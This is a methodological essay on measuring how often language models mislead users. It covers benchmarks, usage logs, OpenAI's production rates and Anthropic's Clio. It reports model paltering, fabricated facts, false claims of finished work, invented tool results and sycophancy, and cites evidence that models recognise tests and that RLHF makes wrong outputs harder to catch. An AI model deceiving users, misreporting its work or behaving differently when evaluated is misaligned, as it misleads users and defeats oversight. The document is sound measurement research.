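A model may easily produce fluent support for its own wrong answers, because they are often ones that its training favoured. An assigned wrong answer may be much harder to support, and Jones and colleagues note that their models struggled to defend some of the false positions coherently. On questions where this happens, a model's spontaneous errors could be more misleading than its assigned ones.

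Suppose nevertheless that the bound does hold for one kind of conversation, which makes up a share *s* of all turns, and call the bound *u*. If nothing is known about the remaining turns, all of them might be misleading, so the most we can say about the whole is

base rate ≤ s × u + (1 − s) × 100%

If the upper bound for factual questions were 70% (an invented figure) and factual questions made up 40% of turns, the upper bound for all turns would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 100%, or 88%. Researchers would need evidence about the other 60% of turns to lower it, and experiments with factual questions cannot supply that evidence.

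It is safest to treat the rate for assigned false answers as a ceiling on the base rate when the comparison stays close to the experiment, with the same version of the model, similar questions, the same behaviour counted in the same unit, a full count of refusals, and no instructions from a business that profits from a slanted answer. Even then, the 68% rate that Jones and colleagues found for assigned false answers would allow a base rate of one in two or one in ten thousand.

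## Benchmark questions and constructed scenarios

Most benchmarks don't tell the model to defend a wrong answer, so the outputs they collect are usually closer to ordinary use than debate transcripts are. But benchmark designers choose every prompt, and a different choice can change the measured rate a lot. *Machine Bullshit* is the clearest example, because Liang and colleagues used the same judge model and the same four labels on outputs from three sets of prompts.

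### One labelling scheme on three sets of prompts

The Marketplace set contains 1,200 scenarios in a simulated shop. A customer is choosing among three products and can see only their prices. The model, acting as the shop's assistant, also has a list of eight features for each product, with some entries missing. In one example, the customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, and the filter type is missing for the cheapest machine. Before RLHF, the model named the two machines that had the filter. After RLHF, it recommended the cheapest machine, saying that it "may meet your requirement" and that the customer needn't worry about battery life because it had a cord.

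BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios, built from 100 assistant roles such as car salesperson, financial adviser and dating coach. Each role comes in four versions, which stress the product's strengths, name its weaknesses, leave important features unspecified, or give no details. In each version, the user asks six types of question, including a request for an overview, a question about a feature the prompt never mentions, and a leading question such as "I'm assuming the risks aren't really a concern, right?"

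Other researchers compiled the political set, which does not involve selling a product. It contains 48 statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 3,000 prompts about political opinions, and 6,000 more with a left- or right-leaning prefix. The rest concern 17 American conspiracy theories, with ten good-faith and ten bad-faith variations for each.

Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF. They also tested six other models without further training: the larger open-weight models Qwen-2.5-72b and Llama-3.3-70b, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The rates still show how much the results depend on the prompts. The table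 gives the increase in each tactic after RLHF.

| Tactic | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

The paper writes these increases with a percent sign and doesn't say whether they are relative or in percentage points. Percentage points are much more likely, because the charts plot shares of responses. The paper also gives before-and-after rates for a related measure from the same shop, which rose by a similar number of points. When the list didn't say whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after.

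If the figures are percentage points, paltering rose 14 times as much in the shop as on the political prompts. Weasel words rose the least of the four tactics in the shop but the most on the other two sets. The prompts probably explain much of these differences. A customer who insists on a HEPA filter gives the assistant a specific fact to leave out. A question about a political opinion seldom does, but it offers plenty of opportunities to be vague.

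Other factors may contribute. A tactic that was already common before RLHF had less room to increase. The retrained models and the shopping scenarios also come from the same earlier project, so the models may have learned habits that suit shopping conversations.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of scenarios in a set. In a more controlled test, Liang and colleagues made three versions of each shopping scenario, in which the cheapest product had the wanted feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. After RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present in 67.9% of the scenarios where it was absent and 84.5% of those where it had no entry. Each version made up a third of the scenarios, so the model made unfounded claims in (67.9% + 84.5%) / 3, or about 51%, of them. If the cheapest product instead had the feature in 90% of conversations, and the other two cases made up 5% each,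 the model would make unfounded claims in only 7.6% of conversations at the same rates.

In the political set, adding a short left- or right-leaning prefix raised Llama-3.3-70b's rate of paltering from 0% to 19% and of empty rhetoric from 4% to 36%. Two thirds of the 9,000 opinion prompts have such a prefix, so the paltering rate across all of them would be about 13%. If only one political question in ten came with a declared viewpoint, the paltering rate would be 1.9%.

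Even without the prefix, weasel words appeared in 36% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 83% (GPT-4o-mini) of responses to the political opinion prompts. The highest figure, 91% for GPT-4o-mini on bad-faith conspiracy prompts, comes from ten variations on each of 17 theories. Responses about the same theory are probably similar, which would make the 170 responses less informative than 170 unrelated ones.

### Questions that most people get wrong

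Researchers who study how people use a model's answers often want questions that participants can't answer from memory. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, wrote 32 two-option questions based on facts from two children's books of curiosities. They tried the questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One asks whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. (About half does.)

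In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and another AI service, and made half of the answers wrong. Some responses gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

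| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Kim and colleagues think this probably comes from their choice of questions and wouldn't hold for questions in general. Someone guessing at random on a two-option question has an even chance of being right. If clearly fewer than half of people get it right, the wrong answer must look more plausible to most of them, so a model's wrong answer matches what they already suspected.

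A smaller study in the same paper found the opposite pattern. Sixteen people asked ChatGPT questions that the researchers had based on real conversations and earlier research, without selecting for low accuracy. The participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. These participants could also ask follow-up questions, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole difference between the two studies.

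Choosing questions that people often get wrong could also raise the rate of misleading rhetoric in a benchmark. A popular misconception probably appears often in a model's training text, which may make the model more likely to repeat it and better able to argue for it. Most requests to a chatbot don't involve a popular misconception, so the rate on these questions would overstate the base rate.

Some questions also pass this kind of filter by luck. If people get a question right exactly half the time, there is a 44% chance that fewer than half of a trial group of 50 will get it right. Some of the 12 questions may therefore be less deceptive than they looked in the trial.

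### Prompts that a model has failed before

Luck matters in the same way when researchers choose prompts because a model once responded badly to them, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Confirmation bias*, a study of whether people can catch a model's mistakes by talking to it. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Before the experiment, the researchers asked the model each question directly and recorded its answer. They then chose each participant's four questions so that the recorded answer was wrong for exactly one of them.

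Participants still chose the correct answer in 72 of the 192 conversations about questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these 72 and found that in 20 of them the model had supported the correct answer and hadn't clearly contradicted itself later. They suggest that participants had worded their prompts differently, that the model's output had varied by chance, or both. So the model was no longer wrong in at least 10% of the 192 conversations. The share could be higher, because the researchers checked only conversations in which the participant chose the correct answer. The paper names GPT-3.5 as the model in most places and GPT-4 in others. If the recorded answers came from GPT-4, the change of model may explain some of the 20 cases.

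Suppose a model responds to 1,000 prompts. It always misleads on 100 of them and has a 10% chance of misleading on each of the other 900. In the first run it misleads on 100 + 90 = 190 prompts, or 19%, and its developer saves those 190 as a benchmark.

The developer then tests the model again on the saved prompts. It misleads on the 100 prompts where it always misleads and on about 9 of the other 90, which gives a rate of 57%, three times its true rate of 19%. The 57% rate also looks like a large improvement on the first run, when the model misled on all of these prompts, even though the model hasn't changed. The benchmark also misses the roughly 81 misleading answers that the model would give on the 810 prompts the developer didn't save.

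A model's failure rate on benchmark prompts can differ greatly from its rate in actual use. Williams and colleagues list GPT-5.4's results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI saved from earlier models' failures, alongside its rates in ChatGPT. These figures measure disallowed content rather than misleading rhetoric, but selecting prompts for past failures would raise the same problem in measuring rhetoric too.

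| Category | Unsafe responses on Challenging Prompts | Rate in ChatGPT, per 100,000 turns | Ratio of the two rates (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

No single correction factor could convert the benchmark results into rates in actual use, because the ratio between the two ranges from 0 to more than 1,000. The benchmark doesn't reliably rank the categories either. GPT-5.4 failed on violence 2.5 times as often as on sexual content in the benchmark, but in ChatGPT the violent content was one-eighth as common as the sexual content.

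### Scenarios with a built-in conflict of interest

In some of the BullshitEval scenarios in *Machine Bullshit*, the model has to sell a supplement that hasn't been fully tested or pitch a fund with opaque strategies. In the controlled version of Marketplace, Liang and colleagues focused on the cheapest product because customers would be most pleased if it had the feature they wanted. The assistant then had to either disappoint the customer with the truth or give them false encouragement.

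One version of the BullshitEval prompts made the conflict of interest explicit by requiring the assistant to serve both the user, who wanted honest advice, and an institution with commercial interests. All four tactics became more common. Unverified claims rose by 26.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (again assuming the paper means percentage points), and GPT-4o-mini's paltering rose by 9.7. Because the rest of each scenario stayed the same, this is good evidence that the conflict itself increased these tactics in the models tested. The comparison may understate the conflict's effect, since many of the original scenarios already had the assistant promoting a product.

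To estimate a base rate, researchers would also need to know how often such conflicts occur in use, because the overall rate is again a weighted average. Suppose a model misleads in 30% of turns with a conflict and 3% of turns without one. In a general-purpose chatbot where 1% of turns involve a conflict, the base rate would be about 3.3%. In a shop's sales assistant where 80% of turns do, it would be 24.6%. (These numbers are invented.) BullshitEval may therefore give a reasonable picture of a model that a company has set up to sell things, but a poor one of the same model helping a student revise an essay.

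### How often readers accept wrong answers

Some benchmark studies measure readers' mistakes, and their results are easily confused with rates of misleading output. Wen and colleagues (2024) used two existing benchmarks with known answers. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, and the researchers reduced each question to two options. A model chose an option and argued for it, and evaluators with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which option was correct. APPS consists of programming problems. Students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run their own tests.

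The main result is that RLHF raised the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct, from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. A second version of the QuALITY training, based on general ratings of chatbots, gave a similar increase, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

These percentages are shares of wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they don't show how often the model was wrong. If a model were wrong on 8% of questions and evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, they would accept a wrong answer on 5.2% of all questions. The acceptance rate also depends on the evaluators and the time limit. Evaluators with an hour for each passage would probably have accepted fewer wrong answers, even with the same wording from the model.

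The researchers also didn't count misleading wording. They describe arguments on QuALITY that invented evidence or quoted the passage selectively, but they don't say what share of outputs did so. The APPS outputs were programs, so they contained little rhetoric to count. Training rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available, and the resulting incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests too. The bugs that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the reading task cast further doubt on the QuALITY result.

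Methods that detect misleading behaviour induced on purpose may fail on misleading behaviour that arises from ordinary training. Earlier work had trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared, and a detector based on the model's internal activity scored 99.3% at identifying these programs, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on the wrong programs from their own RLHF model, it did little better than guessing.

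### When a model can recognise a test

Test prompts often look different from what people type into a chatbot, and a model may notice. If it is more careful when it recognises a test, a benchmark will understate how often it misleads people in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues measured how well a model can recognise such tests. They collected GPT-5.2's runs on six groups of evaluations, including competition mathematics, software repair, and tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers don't want). They also collected real ChatGPT conversations with the same model. A separate instance of GPT-5.2 then read each full record and classified it as an evaluation or ordinary use.

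This detector classified between 98.9% and 100% of the runs in each group as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the production conversations. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the production conversations it wrongly flagged, people were casually trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

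The result shows that GPT-5.2 can tell these evaluations from ordinary use when asked, but not that the model did so during the evaluations or would have responded differently if it had. The detector also had an advantage because it could read the model's response as well as the prompt.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.2's reasoning during the runs showed signs that it recognised the tests. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 26.8% of runs on scheming tests and 0.018% of production conversations. It did so in 1.2% of runs on tests of reward hacking, where a model can earn a high score without doing the task properly. The model therefore usually didn't mention being evaluated, even on alignment tests that the detector identified almost every time.

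There is some evidence that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. When the model reasoned about being tested or about how its work would be judged, this appeared to influence its decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in responses that the researchers regenerated from real conversations. But this evidence depends on interpreting the model's reasoning. A stronger experiment would present the same requests with and without the features that reveal a test and compare how often the model misleads.

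The researchers did not design any of these evaluations to measure misleading rhetoric. A model that recognises a test might be more scrupulous, or it might treat an invented car sale as role play and exaggerate more freely. Suppose a model misleads in 1% of the conversations it takes for tests and 4% of all others. A benchmark it always recognised would give a rate of 1%. In ordinary use, if it mistook 5.38% of conversations for tests, the rate would be 3.8%. The 1% and 4% figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much the rate of misleading rhetoric really differs between the two kinds of conversation.

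A model could distinguish evaluations from real conversations almost perfectly because the evaluations contain things that people seldom type. Its success would be direct evidence that the sampling frame differs from the target population, which is a problem even if recognizing an evaluation does not change the model's behavior.

### Controlled comparisons and known answers

The choice of prompts matters less when researchers compare two conditions on the same prompts. In *Machine Bullshit*, all four tactics became more common on all three prompt sets after RLHF, though the size of the increase depended heavily on the prompts. The evidence that RLHF made these small models more misleading is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any individual rate.

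Liang and colleagues used the same design to test the effect of asking a model to reason before it answers. On BullshitEval, asking for reasoning consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering (by 20.9 and 11.5 points for GPT-4o-mini) and reduced weasel words in most of the models. This effect would be hard to measure from usage logs, because people who ask a chatbot to reason step by step probably ask different questions from those who don't.

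Comparisons of this kind can also show what helps readers. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned the types of response to questions, so they could isolate the effect of adding sources. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with the answer from 78.2% to 68.2%. The exact figures depend on the 12 unusual questions, but the questions can't explain the difference between the two groups of responses.

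Benchmarks also supply the facts needed to judge a response. For QuALITY, three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answer to each question. In Marketplace, the product list shows what the assistant knew and the customer didn't. These facts matter most for paltering, because the labeller has to know what the response left out. If a chatbot in BullshitEval praises a used car's colour, the researchers can check the scenario and see that the engine misfires, whereas a labeller who finds the same praise in a usage log may have no way to find out what was wrong with the car.

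## Logs of ordinary use: what they contain and leave out

A usage log has a realistic mix of requests because people typed them for their own purposes. But it has no correct answers to check the responses against, and it never includes everyone's conversations. Logs differ mainly in how conversations get into them. Some come from public sites that give people free access in return for their chats, some from people who sell researchers a copy of their chat history, and some from companies' records of their own products.

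### Public collections

WildChat is a public collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its collectors gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, if they agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute for OpenAI's private logs.

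The terms of access probably affected who took part. Free GPT-4 would have appealed most to people who weren't already paying for it, and anyone with a confidential legal or medical problem had a good reason to go elsewhere. Sheahan and Carroll also expected the collection to underrepresent sensitive conversations. If models hide their uncertainty more often about illness or debt than about homework, the rate measured in WildChat will be too low.

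The conversations are also short. In Sheahan and Carroll's random sample of about 100,000, roughly 67% had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single message that only greeted the model. Replies to greetings are very unlikely to mislead anyone, but removing them would raise the measured rate of misleading rhetoric by only about 3% of its value (1 ÷ 0.97). The shortage of long conversations could matter more, especially if models tend to defend their own earlier overstatements. WildChat also contains few conversations in which the model works through a long task with tools, so models have few chances to claim they finished work they never did.

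The responses in WildChat come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so labelling them would measure models that are now several years old. Sheahan and Carroll kept the conversations but had newer models rewrite the final response. This method predicted the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT to within a factor of about three on average. Other researchers have built benchmarks from WildChat by picking out difficult prompts, so rates on those benchmarks don't estimate rates in ordinary use, even though real users wrote the prompts.

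### Donated histories

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses chat histories from 2,626 people in the United States. The data company Measure Protocol recruited volunteers and paid them for their ChatGPT or Gemini histories from July to October 2025, which contained more than 1.1 million user prompts. These histories are newer than WildChat, cover two companies' products, and can include conversations that people had before they thought of sharing them.

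People who sell their chat histories differ from the general population. Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, compared an earlier version of this collection with census data. Of the 2,499 American donors, 58.2% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 29.0% of adults, and 52.0% lived in households with incomes under $50,000, compared with 30.2%. Of the 3,805 Indian donors, 89.4% were aged 18 to 34 and 76.5% were men. Bilal and colleagues point out that some of the age gap is to be expected because chatbot users are younger than the general population.

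Researchers can correct for a difference like this by weighting. Suppose that 0.2% of the responses to people aged 18 to 34 are misleading and 0.4% of those to older people (invented rates), and that people in both groups send the same number of messages on average. With the American donors' ages, the overall rate would be 0.582 × 0.2% + 0.418 × 0.4%, or 0.28%. With the census ages, it would be 0.34%. To estimate a base rate for a chatbot, the weights should come from the ages of its users, which outside researchers may not know. Weighting by age also can't correct for whatever makes some people willing to sell their conversations.

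Donors to the newer collection contributed over 400 prompts each on average, so its 1.1 million prompts amount to far fewer independent observations. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by grouping conversations by user in their statistical models.

They also divided sessions of more than ten prompts into "subchats", because people often raise several unrelated subjects in one session. A new subchat begins when a prompt of more than three words shares no uncommon word with the one before. This is a sensible way to separate subjects, but it could distort a count of misleading conversations. Suppose a chatbot praises an investment fund and the user then asks, "So what could go wrong?" The rule may put the answer about risks in a new subchat, so a labeller would see the praise without the correction.

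The division produced about 395,000 subchats. Wang and colleagues analysed about 43,100 on finance and 41,500 on health, together roughly a fifth of the total. They looked for users who repeated a request or said they didn't understand the response. Neither signal measures misleading rhetoric, since a misled user may be satisfied with the response.

The analyses of these histories distinguish ChatGPT from Gemini but not the versions of each, which would affect a study of rhetoric because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, during the collection period. Bilal and colleagues also translated about 144,000 non-English messages from India with Google Translate. Machine translation may add or drop a word such as "might", so researchers counting weasel words would do better to work in the original language.

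### Provider logs

Companies' own logs are much larger and more current, but outsiders can rarely see them. The public gets totals instead, which the company may compile with software, such as Anthropic's Clio, that analyses conversations without people reading them. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 without needing users to volunteer. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4.

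The researchers left out several kinds of traffic. They give no rates of misbehaviour for most of it, so the reasons in this table are conjectures about how each kind might differ from the conversations they kept.

| Traffic left out | Why misleading rhetoric could be more common there | Why it could be less common there |
|---|---|---|
| People who don't share their data for model improvement | They may ask about confidential matters, such as a lawsuit, where the facts are uncertain | They may be careful users who supply more detail |
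| Temporary chats | People may use them for embarrassing health questions, which invite false reassurance | Many may be quick factual lookups |
| OpenAI employees | Staff may deliberately provoke failures | Staff know what the model can't do |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Business reports and marketing copy leave room for empty rhetoric | Employers may supply reliable data to work from |
| API (other companies' software calling the model) | A company can instruct the model to sell its products | Much of the output may be data that only a program reads |
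| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Long tasks give the model more chances to overstate what it did | Program code contains little persuasive wording |
| Conversations with attached files | A summary can omit an inconvenient clause in a contract | The model can quote the file and has less need to invent |

The API exclusion probably matters most for misleading rhetoric. When Liang and colleagues gave their simulated assistants an institution's commercial interests to serve, all four tactics became more common. A company that builds a sales assistant on GPT-5.4 would do so through the API, so leaving out this traffic probably lowers the measured rate among responses that customers read. But it could raise the rate per turn if most API output is text that no person reads.

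A model that has been given a file may invent less, but it has more material to omit, so I expect samples that exclude conversations with attached files to miss paltering in particular.

 

Williams and colleagues also counted only the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 models, which reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a faster model answered most questions in ChatGPT at the time. On prompts representative of ChatGPT use, OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 11.6% of the faster model's responses, compared with 4.8% for the Thinking version. If misleading rhetoric follows the same pattern, it is less common in Thinking models than in ChatGPT as a whole.

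The size of the coverage error depends partly on how much of the population is missing, and Williams and colleagues don't say how much traffic they left out.

### Rates for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, four of which come closest to misleading rhetoric. The table gives OpenAI's definitions, slightly simplified, with the rates for GPT-5.4 and its predecessor in the study, GPT-5.2.

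| Category | What counts | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 assistant turns | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 assistant turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presenting information as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Misrepresented work completion | Claiming to have done the task or answered the question without doing so | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 246.8 | 244.0 |
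| Invented or misstated tool results | Misreporting what a tool returned, or inventing a result and attributing it to a tool | 206.8 | 65.0 |

The four GPT-5.4 rates add up to 1,035 per 100,000, but one response can fall into several categories. For example, a model that invents a search result may also be fabricating a fact. The share of turns with at least one of the four behaviours is therefore between 0.32% and 1.04%. The lower figure applies if every case in the smaller categories also counts as a fabricated fact, and the higher figure applies if no categories overlap. Both figures depend on the judge model's labels being correct.

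The labels depend partly on the model's private reasoning, which users never see. If the model gives a user the wrong opening time for a museum, the response counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning shows that the model made the time up. A mistaken belief doesn't count, even though the user is misinformed either way. The 322.3 figure is therefore much narrower than a rate of false statements.

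Outside researchers usually can't see this reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from their judge model, results worsened most for concealed uncertainty, and the error in predicting its rate in ChatGPT roughly tripled. This is expected, because a confident sentence looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. Even when researchers can see the reasoning, the method works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent.

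No category covers paltering, empty rhetoric or weasel words. A judge model might count some paltering as concealed uncertainty because it presents incomplete information as complete, but the definition of that category doesn't depend on whether an omission slants the picture. Weasel words make a response sound less certain, which is almost the reverse of concealed uncertainty. So adding up the four rates wouldn't give a rate of misleading rhetoric, even for the conversations the study sampled.

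### Earlier and later figures from OpenAI

The GPT-5 system card reports higher rates for a broader behaviour, deception, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over conversations representative of real use and flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

At 2.1%, gpt-5-thinking would have about 2,100 cases per 100,000 responses, twice the combined total for GPT-5.4's four categories. The two figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that deception halved in seven months. The 2.1% covers several types of deception, some of them minor. One type is omitting citations that the model's instructions require, and in many of those cases there was nothing relevant to cite. None of GPT-5.4's four categories covers missing citations. OpenAI also used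 a different monitor, which on an internal test set was right about 81% of the responses it flagged and caught 84% of the deceptive ones.

The same card reports a decrease in sycophancy without giving the starting rate. In early tests on live traffic, random samples of responses from GPT-5's faster model showed 69% less sycophancy than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less for paying users. A 69% decrease could be from 10% to 3.1% or from 0.1% to 0.03%, so we can't work out a base rate from this result.

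Later system cards split deception into categories. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI added two behaviours to those it had tracked for GPT-5: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A single total for "deception" would therefore have covered different behaviours in the two cards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports some rates that are higher than GPT-5.4's and some that are lower. OpenAI estimated GPT-5.5's rates before release by having it write new final responses to past conversations. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details caused some false alarms. The card doesn't explain how, but removing a name or date from a conversation might make a response that relies on it look invented.

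### Why a rate needs a date

A rate from a log can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose that 3% of a chatbot's responses to shopping questions are misleading and 0.2% of its other responses. If shopping makes up 2% of turns, the overall rate is 0.26%. If a new shopping feature raises that share to 10%, the overall rate becomes 0.48%, with the same model behaving in the same way. (These numbers are also invented.)

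Real rates change a good deal from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more within one model's time in use than between one model and the next, although the largest changes between models exceeded the largest weekly changes. They excluded weeks with unusually small samples, so sparse data are unlikely to explain all of the variation. They also excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its time in use. The study doesn't show how much the figure of 246.8 for concealed uncertainty would have changed by April 2026.

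The sampling dates also complicate comparisons between models. The GPT-5.2 conversations come from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, which includes the Christmas holidays, while the GPT-5.4 conversations come from two weeks in March. A 1% difference, as for concealed uncertainty, is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. The threefold rise in invented or misstated tool results is harder to attribute to the season. When GPT-5.4 responded to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period, its rate was 198.2 per 100,000, close to the 206.8 in actual use, so the model or the software around it probably caused most of the rise.

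The best sampling period depends on the claim. To describe a model's typical behaviour, researchers need several weeks spread over its time in use. The most recent weeks are probably a better guide to next month's rate, and Williams and colleagues came to think that they should have relied more on recent conversations.

### No answer key

The main weakness of logs is that nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions in them. Bilal and colleagues list "Best mortgage for me?" as one typical request. To judge whether a response to it was misleading, a labeller would need to know the user's income and plans, and what lenders were offering that week, but the log may contain none of this.

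A labeller can check factual claims by searching for the answer. When OpenAI tested GPT-5, it used a model with web access to pick out and check the claims in each response. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is reassuring about missed errors, but disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large next to the 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims that the model marked as wrong. OpenAI's system card also gives no breakdown of the claims people assessed, so the 75% is hard to interpret.

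Checking claims one at a time still misses paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A web search might turn up the risks of a well-known investment fund, but it won't show that the user needs the money back in six months.

Reviewers who can read the model's reasoning don't need an answer key to check whether the response matches it. This check can reveal doubts that the response left out, but not mistakes in the reasoning itself or risks the reasoning never covered.

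Some conversations contain the evidence needed to check the model's answer. If a user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, a labeller can compare the two. A labeller can also compare an answer with tool results if the log records them. Researchers could restrict a study to such conversations and get more reliable labels, including labels for paltering, but the resulting rate would cover only questions that come with source material. People who paste in a contract may get more accurate answers than people who describe it from memory.

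Labellers should be able to mark a response as impossible to judge, and researchers should report how often they did. In an invented example, labellers can judge 70% of the responses in a log and find 1% of those misleading, which is 0.7% of the total. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%. Reporting 1% would assume that the responses nobody could judge are misleading at the same rate as the rest. Their rate may well be higher, because an answer that a labeller can't check is often one that the user couldn't check either.

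## Measuring a rate without reading people's conversations

To label the responses in a company's log, somebody normally has to read conversations about other people's illnesses, debts and marriages. Anthropic built Clio to avoid this. A language model reads the conversations, and analysts see only totals and summaries for large groups of them.

### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with six main steps:

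1. **Sampling.** Clio takes a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, leaving out business customers.
2. **Extraction.** A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions limit it to two sentences and forbid names and other identifying details.
3. **Clustering.** Software turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
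4. **Description.** A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from a group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without personal details.
5. **Minimum group sizes.** Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
6. **Privacy audit.** A model rates each description from 1 (it could identify an individual) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and Clio removes the groups whose descriptions contain private information.

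Clio can sample conversations in two ways, and the choice can change the measured rate. It can draw conversations at random, so that long and short ones are equally likely to be chosen, or it can draw responses at random and keep the conversation each one came from, which favours long conversations. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of conversations contain two responses and 10% contain twenty, and that something misleading happens in 0.1% of the short ones and 1% of the long ones. Drawing conversations gives a rate of 0.19%. Drawing responses gives about 0.57%, or somewhat less, because Clio then analyses each conversation only up to the response it drew.

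Anthropic tested the accuracy of the summaries and groups, and how much private information survived each step.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries that human reviewers judged accurate, out of 200 | 96% |
| Conversations that didn't clearly belong in their group | 3% on average |
| Invented conversations that Clio matched to the right one of 20 ordinary topics | 94% |
| Invented conversations that Clio matched to the right one of 18 harmful or unethical topics | 84% |
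| Raw conversations with private information | about 10% |
| Conversation summaries with private information | about 1.5% |
| Group descriptions with private information | none found |

A model acting as auditor produced the privacy figures from 5,000 conversations. On a test set of 1,237 examples, it was right 98% of the time about whether the text was private.

The accuracy figures mostly measure how well Clio identifies what a conversation is about. A summary can get the topic right without mentioning that the assistant left out the risks of an investment. The reviewers also found that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes omitted some of the user's requests.

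Tamkin and colleagues describe other limits of Clio. The model that summarises conversations can miss sarcasm or invent details. Clio's data include what people typed but not what they did afterwards. Because it works by finding patterns across many conversations, it isn't useful for finding rare behaviours, and a pattern it doesn't find may still exist. They advise treating its results as leads for further investigation.

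### Finding patterns and measuring rates

Clustering helps analysts find things they hadn't thought to look for. Anthropic used it to discover a set of automated accounts generating keywords for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

The size of a group doesn't measure how common a behaviour is, though. If Clio produced a group called "reassure users about risky investments", containing 0.3% of conversations, the reassurance would be justified in some of them. Misleading reassurance about a medical symptom or a lease would be in other groups, because Clio sorts conversations mainly by subject. Tamkin and colleagues also point out that several groups may describe the same behaviour. The size of each group depends on how many groups the analysts ask for, a number Anthropic keeps secret because people who abuse the service could use it to work out how much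 coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

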